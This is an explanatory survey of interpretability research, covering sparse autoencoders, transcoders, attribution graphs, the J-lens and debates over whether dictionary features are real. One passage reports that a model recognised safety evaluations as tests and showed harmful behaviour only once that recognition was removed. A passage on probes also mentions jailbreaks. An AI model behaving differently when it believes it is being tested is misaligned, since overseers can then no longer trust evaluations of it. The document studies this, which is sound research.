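The work on the one-layer model left open whether the method would work on a model that people use. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the model, with 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active. Dead features, which never activate, became more common as the dictionaries grew, and the 34 million include many of them.

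The best-known feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge. It responds to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder learned its dictionary from text alone. Other features respond to errors in code or to deception. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into the deception features, because a model has to represent lies to understand a story about a liar.

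They tested features by steering, which means fixing a feature's activation at a chosen value c while the model writes:

x′ = x + (c − f_i) d_i

Radford and colleagues had steered a model's output by fixing a single unit, their sentiment neuron, at 1 or −1. Clamping a feature instead changes the model's activations along a learned direction. Setting the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest natural value made Claude describe itself as the bridge.

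Steering shows that a direction has the expected effect on the output. It is weaker evidence about the feature's normal role, because the feature never reaches such extreme values without intervention. Steering also doesn't show which earlier features activate the bridge feature, so researchers needed circuits to find them.

### Circuits made of features

Cunningham and colleagues had already traced a small circuit. They picked a feature near the end of the 70-million-parameter model that predicts a closing parenthesis, removed the features of the previous layer one at a time, and noted which removals most weakened its activation. They repeated this layer by layer to build a tree of the earlier features that contributed to it. Those features detected text that often comes before a closing parenthesis, such as dates and acronyms.

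Marks, Rager and colleagues made this systematic in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained autoencoders on the attention blocks, the MLP blocks and the residual stream, used gradients to estimate how much each feature affected a chosen output, and kept the features and connections whose estimated effects were above a threshold. This resembles the search of Conmy and colleagues, with features in place of heads and whole MLPs. The method also helped correct a classifier that was meant to recognize professions from short biographies but had learned to rely on gender, because the two were correlated in its training data. After the researchers inspected the features in its circuit and removed the ones that seemed to be about gender, the classifier relied much more on profession.

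MLP layers remained a problem for this approach. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out that an autoencoder's feature is usually a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. The effect of one feature on another through an MLP layer therefore depends on which neurons are active, so an effect measured on one input may not hold for another.

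Their solution was the transcoder. An autoencoder takes a layer's activations and rebuilds the same activations. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and tries to produce its output, through a much wider layer of sparsely active features. It can then stand in for the MLP layer, and its features replace the neurons. The direct contribution of feature i to the input of a later feature j, along the residual stream, is

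f_i × (e_j · d_i)

where d_i is the direction that feature i writes and e_j is the encoder row of feature j. The second factor depends only on the weights. Suppose the weight from a "Dallas" feature to a "Texas" feature is 1.5. If "Dallas" has an activation of 2, it adds 3 to the input of "Texas". In a text about Chicago it adds nothing, but the weight is still 1.5. This is how Olah and colleagues had read the weights into their car detector, except that the features no longer have to be neurons.

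Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The features were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as those of autoencoders. The researchers also used transcoders to learn more about how GPT-2 small continues a span of years with a larger number. But a transcoder learns only to match the MLP's output. It may compute that output differently, and then its circuit would describe the transcoder rather than the model.

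### From Dallas to Austin

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended transcoders to whole models. Its cross-layer transcoder lets a feature read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Without this, a feature that persists through ten layers would show up as a chain of ten nearly identical features.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. It might also have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

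To find out, they built an attribution graph, a diagram of how features affect one another on a single prompt:

1. Run the model on the prompt, and record which transcoder features are active and where each attention head attends.
2. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the real MLP, add the difference as an error node.
3. Hold the attention patterns fixed, along with the scale factors of the normalization steps. The effects of features on one another are then linear, as Ameisen and colleagues intended, and can be added up.
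4. Calculate the direct effect of every active feature, error node and input token on every later feature and on the output.
5. Remove the nodes and connections that contribute little to the answer.
6. Group features with similar meanings by hand.

In the simplified graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group that makes the model say the name of a capital. The Texas features and this "say a capital" group both activate a group that promotes "Austin". Alongside this two-step reasoning, the graph has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that doesn't pass through Texas.

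Because the graph describes the substitute model, Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's predictions on the original. They had fixed the labels and groups before measuring any effects. First they inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting Dallas weakened the Texas and Austin groups but left "say a capital" almost unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but hardly affected Texas. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital.

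They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

The swap is the strongest test, because a model that had only memorized that Dallas goes with Austin should not produce the capital of California when Texas is replaced with California in the middle of the computation. Some of the other measurements are less independent than they look. The researchers held activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so any effects on features before that layer agreed with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and give most weight to the model's final output. Swaps also needed a stronger intervention when the new features represented a place that is not an American state.

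The same paper describes a case of planning. Asked for a rhyming couplet, the model followed a line ending in "grab it" with one ending in "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. The researchers tried suppressing both features and switching on one for "green" at different positions. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

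### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say that even in those the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The one-quarter estimate is rough and depends on what satisfied them, but it helps correct the impression of neatness that the Dallas diagram gives.

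Error nodes are one reason for the failures. They make up the difference between the features' combined output and the true output of each MLP layer. But an error node has no label and no inputs in the graph, so if an important step happens inside one, researchers can't use the graph to interpret that step or trace it further back.

The graph also doesn't explain attention patterns, which it takes as given. It shows that information moved from the word "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why a head attended to that word. For some circuits, the missing part would be most of the explanation. With an induction head, for example, the graph would show the copying but not how the head found the right place to copy from.

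*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) uses a toy model with a known algorithm to show that a cross-layer transcoder can turn a circuit with several steps into a sum of one-step circuits. For example, suppose one layer computes p = (x and y) and the next computes q = (p and z). When x, y and z are all present, a faithful transcoder needs two active features, one for each step. A cross-layer transcoder can instead use a single feature that detects all three and writes both p and q. The outputs are identical and fewer features are active, so the sparsity penalty favors the single feature, even though it hides the fact that q is computed from p.

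The paper has only preliminary evidence that this also happens in real language models. If it does, the Dallas result is probably more reliable than it might seem, because the error removes intermediate steps and Lindsey and colleagues found one. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin is more doubtful, because some of it could be two-step reasoning that the transcoder shows as a single step.

Other groups can now run such checks. The open-source program *circuit-tracer* builds attribution graphs and carries out the interventions. *The Residual Stream*, a newsletter from the feature-exploration site Neuronpedia, lists ready-made cross-layer transcoders for openly available models such as Llama 3.2 1B.

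### One direction for every word

By July 2026, some of the same researchers at Anthropic were using a dictionary that did not come from an autoencoder. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the directions in the residual stream that dispose a model to say a particular word, either immediately or later. Their dictionary has one direction for each token in the vocabulary at each layer.

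They find these directions with a method they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A small change to the residual stream h at layer ℓ changes the stream at the final layer, at the same position and at later ones. For small changes the relationship is linear, and a matrix of derivatives (a Jacobian) describes it. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over positions and over a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t for all t′ ≥ t

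Multiplying J_ℓ by W_U, the matrix that turns the final stream into token scores, gives one row per token, and each row is that token's J-lens vector.

Averaging over prompts separates what a direction means from how one prompt happens to use it. Suppose that pushing the stream along some direction raises the score of "Texas" by 1 in every prompt, and the score of "Austin" by 5 in the 1% of prompts that ask for a capital. "Austin" looks like the better label in those prompts, but the average effect is 1 for "Texas" and 0.05 for "Austin".

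This dictionary has a vector for each token in the vocabulary, which is more vectors than the stream has dimensions, so there are again many ways to rebuild an activation from it. Gurnee and colleagues choose among them using sparsity, much as an autoencoder does. They define the J-space as all sums of at most k J-lens vectors with non-negative weights, and acknowledge that the choice of k is somewhat arbitrary. An autoencoder learns whatever directions can rebuild the activations from a few at a time, and somebody then has to label them, whereas each J-lens vector is labeled from the start because it is defined by its effect on a particular word.

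When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five after being told to introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" in the middle layers, though neither word was in the prompt or the answer. Words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" also ranked near the top until the last few layers, where the next token replaced them. The readings from roughly the first third of the model were mostly noise.

When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently and make many simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. In some safety evaluations, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognized the situation as a test. Removing the directions for these words sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before.

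Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace in neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses the comparison from the perspective of neuroscience. This commentary is not a fully independent check, because it grew out of exchanges with one of the researchers, and Dehaene and Naccache's questions led to some of the changes in the report. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

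The J-lens doesn't replace the larger dictionaries. It has no vector for a concept that takes several tokens to write, although Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions that can handle some of these concepts. They also report that most of the model's features lie outside the J-space, including much of what it uses to parse text and choose grammatical words. To study those features, researchers still need directions that aren't tied to particular words.

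## Whether dictionaries find the network's own units

Dictionary features are usually much easier to interpret than neurons, but that may not show that the network uses them. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that the images that most strongly activate even a random direction can look coherent. Similarly, another dictionary, or one trained on a network that had learned nothing, might give features that look just as meaningful. Researchers who agree that single neurons respond to a mix of features disagree about what dictionaries find. Some expect a good enough dictionary to list the features the network itself uses, while others regard a dictionary as one of many convenient ways to describe the activations.

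Some plans for AI safety depend on whether dictionaries find the network's own units. Researchers hoped to list every feature in a model and then use the list to verify, for instance, that the model will never lie. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that this seems to presuppose that the network has a single correct decomposition and that dictionaries can find it.

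### Training the same dictionary twice

Paulo and Belrose tested this by training two dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. Each had 32,768 features for describing the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

The features of a dictionary come in an arbitrary order, so the researchers first had to match them across the two dictionaries. They used an algorithm that pairs the features one-to-one and makes the average cosine similarity as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder columns, and counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. This standard is fairly lenient, since two directions with a similarity of 0.7 are still about 45 degrees apart, but only 42%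 of the features met it. The figure was 30% for dictionaries with 131,072 features trained on an MLP layer of the much larger Llama 3 8B.

Some features without a counterpart were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 in an automated test. The feature it was paired with in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something else. On average, though, shared features were easier to describe.

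Both dictionaries could be right if the network has more features than either can hold and each finds a different selection. But if every dictionary drew its features at random from a common pool, with a 42% chance of including any given one, only about 1% (0.58⁸) of the features in one dictionary would be missing from eight others. Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries, and about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Either some features are far easier to find than others, or many are accidents of a single training run. The most frequently active features tended to appear in all nine dictionaries, and the rarest in only one, although there were many exceptions.

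The overlap also depends on the method. It fell when the dictionaries were larger or used more features at once, and rose with longer training. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found more than 90% overlap with smaller dictionaries that used a ReLU and the original sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that this older design gives more stable features than TopK. They concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and not a complete list of what the model uses.

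### Blue squares and Einstein

Changing the size of a dictionary also changes its features. Bricken and colleagues had already seen a feature for "the" split into more than a hundred narrower ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) examined how dictionaries of different sizes relate. They call a set of units "canonical" if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be broken down further.

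Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries, with between 768 and 98,304 features each, on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, then added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. If a feature improved the smaller dictionary's reconstructions, it carried information that the smaller one had missed. If it made them worse, the smaller dictionary already contained that information, which was now counted twice. They found many features of both types, so the small dictionaries were incomplete, but part of the large ones' capacity also went to describing the same things in a different way.

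Some of these redundant features resembled several features of the smaller dictionary at once, which suggests that they were combinations of those features. Leask and colleagues explain how this can happen using the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and each shape, needs two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each coloured shape, so it needs only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the larger dictionary, even though the network itself has only six features.

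To look for such combinations in GPT-2, they trained a second dictionary on the directions of the first. It split an "Einstein" feature into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. This is weaker evidence than the blue square, because nobody knows which units GPT-2 actually uses. The network might have a separate direction for Einstein that lies close to those for scientists and Germany because these topics often occur together. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues stored related features side by side when space was short, and a second dictionary could break those down too.

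A related problem, feature absorption, can make a clearly labelled feature misleading. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The "lion" direction can include the information about the first letter, so the dictionary can use one fewer active feature by switching off "starts with L" whenever the word is "lion". Someone relying on the label "starts with L" would not expect this exception. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers from many of the field's main groups, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) list absorption among the signs that sparsity is a poor proxy for interpretability. A dictionary that is large and sparse enough ends up with a separate feature for every data point.

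### An atomic theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that the variation between dictionaries is compatible with a fixed set of true features. They start from the assumption that a model represents a text x as

f(x) = Az(x)

Here z(x) lists how strongly each feature is present, with at most K values above zero, and the columns of A are the features' directions. Under certain conditions, this description is provably the only efficient one. Every other exact dictionary needs at least K active features, and any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least 2K.

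The proof requires features to occur in every combination and with freely varying strengths. The blue square example meets neither condition, because no shape is both blue and green, and every property is either fully present or absent. Nine features can therefore describe the coloured shapes with one active feature instead of two without contradicting the theorem. If an object could be blue with a strength of 0.3 and square with a strength of 0.9, a single "blue square" direction could not reproduce it exactly, because that direction mixes the two in a fixed proportion. How well the theorem applies to language models depends on how freely their features combine, and many properties of text exclude one another.

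Peng and colleagues also derive predictions testable without knowing the true features. A small dictionary should find the most common features, and larger dictionaries should keep those and add rarer ones. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. For principal component analysis, the overlap was mostly zero and never above 15%.

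The researchers also made a more surprising prediction about splitting: a broad feature that disappears when a dictionary grows should return when the dictionary grows further, because both the broad feature and its narrower versions are real. They tested this with groups of nested concepts, such as places within larger places. At every level, one of the two largest dictionaries recovered the concepts best, and some broad features did get worse before they came back.

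This is the best evidence so far that dictionaries converge, but it covers a small part of a large dictionary. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, or 2% of the features in the largest one. The results are also compatible with those of Paulo and Belrose, who found more overlap between small dictionaries and between common features. A match between dictionaries doesn't show that the model uses the feature, because both dictionaries might reflect the same regularity in the texts.

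### Networks that learned nothing

Repeating the analysis on an untrained network is one way to distinguish what a network has learned from regularities in the text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, the revised version of the study of random networks mentioned earlier. They trained dictionaries on the ordinary models and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they also gave each token in the trained model a new random vector every time it occurred.

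Each feature's automatic description was scored by how well a language model could use it to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. The small-model result fits with that of Bricken and colleagues, who could distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one by such scores.

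It makes sense that a random network can do well here. In all versions except the control, a given word always enters the network as the same vector, and random layers don't completely scramble it. A dictionary can therefore find a feature that responds to "lion", and "responds to the word lion" is then an accurate description. Heap and colleagues checked how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models it became more spread out in later layers, as expected if the features grow more abstract. In the random ones, features mostly kept to one or a few tokens. So the trained networks contained something extra that the standard scores didn't measure. Heap and colleagues say that their result counts against the scores and does not show that dictionaries miss what a model has learned.

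Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the reverse. They kept the trained network, Gemma 2 2B, and prevented parts of the dictionary from learning. In one version, all 73,728 directions stayed fixed at random values, and only the encoder could learn when to use them. In another, the encoder's weights stayed random. In a third, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

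| Dictionary | Share of variance it reconstructs | Score for editing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random values | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random values | 0.58 | about 0.6 |
| Encoder weights fixed at random values | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The two columns come from different types of sparse autoencoder. The editing score measures whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, while still answering that Parisians speak French. The version with directions near random values also scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, close to the fully trained version's 0.90.

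That version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as 0.8r + 0.6u, where r is the random start and training can set u to any direction at right angles to r. If u points at a true feature, the result has a similarity of about 0.6 with that feature, whereas a random direction in this model's 2,304 dimensions would typically have about 0.02. Training can therefore put a lot of information into the directions. The fully frozen versions are a fairer test of random features, and they did clearly worse on both measures in the table. Even so, the fact that a random dictionary scored 0.6 for targeted edits is a good reason not to treat such edits as proof that a feature is real, since with tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

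Korznikov and colleagues also tested dictionaries on synthetic data with known features. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had recovered nearly all the features in such a test in 2022, but with only twice as many features as dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, each of the four types of autoencoder reconstructed about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all common ones.

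This test is hard because, by the formula from compressed sensing, recovering the features takes on the order of 20 × ln(160), or about 100, dimensions, and the data had no more than that. Still, when all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while a similar method called BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200. Paulo and Belrose found TopK less stable than the older design, so the most stable method isn't necessarily the one that finds the true features.

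### Detecting harmful requests

If dictionaries find the concepts that a model uses, they should be useful for detecting those concepts. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to use them to detect harmful intent in users' requests. The standard tool for this is a linear probe. Researchers collect activation vectors x from harmful and harmless requests and train a direction w so that w · x is high for the harmful ones. A sparse probe on a dictionary works the same way, but it uses the activations of a few features instead of the whole vector.

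The team thought that a good dictionary would help most with unfamiliar requests. An ordinary probe can learn accidental patterns in its training examples, such as a phrase that is common in the harmful ones. A probe that can only use a few meaningful features should be less prone to this. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a set of notes on this work, reports that the unfamiliar examples were new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Ordinary probes were nearly perfect on them, and the dictionaries did worse. Because of this and parallel work, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority for the time being.

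Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Simple methods without a dictionary achieved similar results to dictionaries in finding spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, uses for which dictionaries had at first seemed promising. In their own summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers add that probes built on dictionaries did not consistently beat the alternatives even in difficult conditions, where one might expect them to help. The researchers did not rule out that dictionaries are useful for other tasks.

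A dictionary can perform worse than a probe for several reasons. It discards whatever its features can't reconstruct, which can be a lot. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers inserted a dictionary with 16 million features into GPT-4, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. A dictionary may also lack the relevant concept. Dictionaries trained on general text tend to lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations have one. And the model may not represent "harmful request" as one concept, in which case a dictionary without that feature would be correct.

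The practical results are only weak evidence that dictionary features are wrong, because a probe gets labelled examples of exactly the concept it has to detect and doesn't have to explain anything else. But nobody can now cite better detection as evidence that dictionaries have found the model's real concepts.

Defenders of dictionaries reply that researchers should use them to discover unknown concepts and use probes to detect known ones. This is reasonable, because nobody can train a probe for a concept that nobody has thought of, whereas a dictionary provides candidates without labelled data. Kantamneni and colleagues, for instance, found a single feature that classified sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical more accurately than the official labels of a well-known dataset. However, dictionaries also need to be compared with simpler tools for discovery, and the same researchers found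 that simpler methods did as well as dictionaries at finding flawed datasets. A dictionary can also suggest useful hypotheses even if it doesn't contain the network's own units.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Checking a model by listing its features requires a good dictionary, and it also requires that everything the model has learned be stored in a form that a dictionary can list. This second requirement is the strong feature hypothesis, which combines several claims that could be true or false separately.

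The first is that features are linear. As Sharkey and colleagues define this, the vector for several concepts together is the sum of their separate vectors, and a stronger concept has a longer vector. They distinguish the weak claim that some concepts work like this from the strong claim that all of them do. Successful probes, steering and dictionaries support the weak claim. Sharkey and colleagues consider the strong claim false for some models, and cite the polytope work of Black and colleagues as part of the evidence.

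A feature can also be linear in this sense without having a single direction, or atom, of its own. Leask and colleagues mention a case that Joshua Engels and colleagues discovered in GPT-2, where the features for the names of the days of the week form a circle. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle in a plane, with Monday at (1, 0) and each later day about 51 degrees further round. Moving two days ahead is a rotation of about 103 degrees, whatever the starting day. No single direction can represent this rotation. Along the horizontal axis, for example, Tuesday and Sunday have the same value, 0.62.

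A dictionary can cover the circle with seven directions, one for each day, but it then lists the days as unrelated entries, and only the angles between the directions preserve their order. Sharkey and colleagues write that such cases refute the older definition of linear features, which allowed each feature only one dimension. Later definitions allow several, so the finding counts against the idea that each feature has a single dictionary direction more than it counts against linearity.

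A model may also have knowledge that it doesn't store as features. A chess program that searches many moves ahead may choose move A over move B because A leads to better positions. In a sense it knows that A is better, but no feature contains the reason. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit, as opposed to explicitly represented. Some knowledge has to be tacit, because even if a network had a feature for the rule that knights move in an L shape, it would still need a mechanism to apply the rule. If applying a rule always required another feature that represented how to apply it, the network would need infinitely many features.

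Even if every part of a computation has its own atom, people may not be able to name all the atoms. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a language model had a counter like this, a dictionary might find its direction, but someone who labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them would probably conclude it was noise or a mixture.

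These arguments show that a dictionary could contain thousands of good features and still not support a guarantee about the whole model. Finding a feature for deception would be informative, but failing to find one would not show that the model can't deceive. The arguments don't show how much of a language model's knowledge is tacit or impossible to name, and a transformer may not do anything like a long search when it predicts one token.

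### Taking the weights apart

Sharkey and colleagues don't recommend going back to the parts that the architecture provides. They write that networks "do not naturally decompose into architectural components" such as neurons, attention heads or whole layers. Heads can also serve several purposes, and some representations seem to extend over several layers. But the studies they cite as showing mixed responses in artificial neurons date from 2015 to 2017 and looked at image classifiers, where some of the evidence was weaker than it seemed. Their statement is better supported as a warning against assuming that neurons are the right parts than as a finding about every kind of network.

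A more basic objection to dictionaries is that they describe the activations that go into or come out of a layer, but the weights carry out the computation. Researchers have therefore tried parameter decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, chosen so that only a few matter for any one input.

Take a layer that reads two units, with "cat" along (0.71, 0.71) and "car" along (0.71, −0.71), and multiplies each unit by 1.41. There are at least two ways to split its weight matrix:

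- One piece handles unit A and another handles unit B. A picture of a cat then needs both pieces, and so does a picture of a car.
- One piece turns the "cat" direction into (1, 1), and another turns the "car" direction into (1, −1). A picture of a cat then needs only the first piece, because the second gives zero.

Both pairs add up to exactly the same matrix. If we choose the split that uses the fewest pieces per input, we get the one based on cats and cars, although the matrix seems to act on each unit separately.

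The pieces found by parameter decomposition have to add up to the real network's weights, which is an advantage over attribution graphs, whose error nodes represent computation that the features fail to reproduce. But parameter decomposition still relies on sparsity to choose between possible descriptions, and sparsity is what leads dictionaries to prefer "blue square" over "blue" and "square". It therefore needs the same checks, including whether two runs find the same pieces and whether a random network gives equally neat ones.

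### Training networks with few connections

Another response is to train a network that is easier to analyze. In November 2025, OpenAI presented transformers trained with sparse weights (most are zero) to make their circuits small enough to understand.

Sparse weights make a neuron's inputs easier to trace. Tracing them back through three layers of 1,000 neurons each involves about two million connections in an ordinary network, but at most 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 if every neuron has only five inputs. Sparse weights should also discourage a network from spreading features over many neurons, because each later neuron that uses a feature needs ten connections if the feature occupies ten neurons, but only one if it has its own neuron.

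Sharkey and colleagues mention related earlier methods that remove the smallest weights from a trained network and then train it a little more, which avoids starting from scratch. They also warn that many earlier attempts to make activations interpretable hurt performance and let superposition return in another form. SoLU had both problems. Sparse weights restrict the connections directly, so they may not fail in the same way, but two features can still share a neuron if that saves connections.

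The more serious limitation is that an ordinary transformer may not solve a task the way a sparse one does. A clean circuit in a sparse network shows only that a transformer can solve the task with a few understandable parts. Similarly, the networks that Leavitt and Morcos trained without selective units didn't show whether other networks use such units. To learn about ordinary models, researchers would have to find the same circuit in one of them and test it there.

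### A test that could settle it

Scores for how easily features can be described cannot show whether dictionaries find a network's own units, because features from random networks also score well. Agreement between dictionaries is better evidence, but dictionaries trained on the same texts with the same kind of penalty might agree for reasons that have little to do with the model.

In a decisive experiment, researchers would train many dictionaries on one language model, varying the starting weights, sizes and methods, and keep the features that nearly all of the dictionaries find. They would then use these features to predict how the model's answers to new prompts change when particular features are removed or swapped. For comparison, they would make the same predictions with an equal number of features found in only one dictionary, with random directions, and with single neurons.

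If the shared features predicted the changes much better than the alternatives and covered most of the model's behaviour, that would be strong evidence that they are the network's own units. If two dictionaries with hardly any features in common predicted the changes equally well, choosing between them would be a matter of convenience. Existing results suggest that the outcome may differ between common and rare features, since dictionaries recover the common ones much more reliably. Finding only the common features would be enough for many kinds of research, but not for a safety check that depends on a complete list, because a dangerous feature might be rare.

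## Whether most neurons in large models have one meaning

Most work on dictionaries started from the belief that single neurons mix too many meanings to study directly. *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, still describes a consensus that interpretability has to move beyond the "neuron-as-a-unit" view. On 15 October, Cammarata argued that this consensus rests on examples that he and others had misread. He had helped write *Zoom In*, the 2020 essay that made polysemantic neurons famous, and now works at the AI startup Goodfire. He thinks, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons in modern language models have one main function. If so, researchers can study the neurons themselves without first training a second network to untangle them.

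### Cats, cars and pool tables

The most famous of these examples is neuron 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. If superposition explains this neuron, cats and cars share it only because they rarely interfere with each other. The network could have paired cats with teapots instead, and we would learn almost nothing from the pairing about how the network represents cats.

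Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he noticed this in about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying the model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* mention further pictures that do or don't excite the neuron. The two explanations disagree about some of them:

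| Picture | If it mixes cats and cars | If it detects V shapes | Reported response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's face | yes | yes | yes |
| Front of a car | yes | yes | yes |
| Corner of a pool table | no | yes | yes |
| Nose of a bullet train | no | yes | yes |
| V-shaped flame | no | yes | yes |
| Snail's shell | no | no | no |

The pool table, the train and the flame suggest that the neuron detects a V shape, because someone who thought it detected only cats and cars would not have predicted them. A stricter test could compare its response to a cat curled up so that no V is visible with its response to a V drawn in black lines. If it responded more strongly to the cat, it would be detecting cats at least in part.

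Cammarata has moved a little in that direction. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes his original conclusion that "it's not a cat and car neuron, it's a V-shape neuron". HeadTopics reports a 30 October revision in which the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. The revised claim is easier to defend, but it explains less. If the neuron prefers the Vs of cats and cars to other Vs, that preference still needs explaining. The V-shape explanation also has to account for the furry legs that Olah and colleagues saw in the images they constructed for this neuron.

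Hindsight is a risk here too, since people are good at finding something that two pictures have in common. A researcher who looks hard enough may discover a real concept that others missed, or may invent one for an arbitrary mixture. To find out which, the researcher has to predict how the neuron will respond to new pictures before measuring the response.

### The car circuit and the last layer

*Zoom In* introduced superposition with a circuit in which a pure car detector feeds into neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues thought the network was storing the car feature across those neurons so that later ones could recover it. Cammarata now says no later neuron uses this combination. He also says it was the only such circuit he ever saw and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published another.

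He suggests instead that the network was generalizing in the ordinary way. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he reports that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons for poses that cars, dogs and other objects share. Suppose one of them responds to anything long and low that faces left. The training data include over a hundred breeds of dog, so the photographs that activate this neuron most would probably show dogs. A researcher would then call it a dog neuron and find its response to cars mysterious.

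The weights should show whether any later neuron adds up the "dog" neurons in the way needed to recover a car. If none does, the only worked example of superposition from an image network fails, but there is still evidence from language models, such as the Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues found spread over many neurons.

The last layer of InceptionV1 had been another reason for pessimism, because almost none of its neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames the architecture, which made the later layers "overflow", and weak tools, which made them look even less coherent than they were. When he retrained the network with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, he found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

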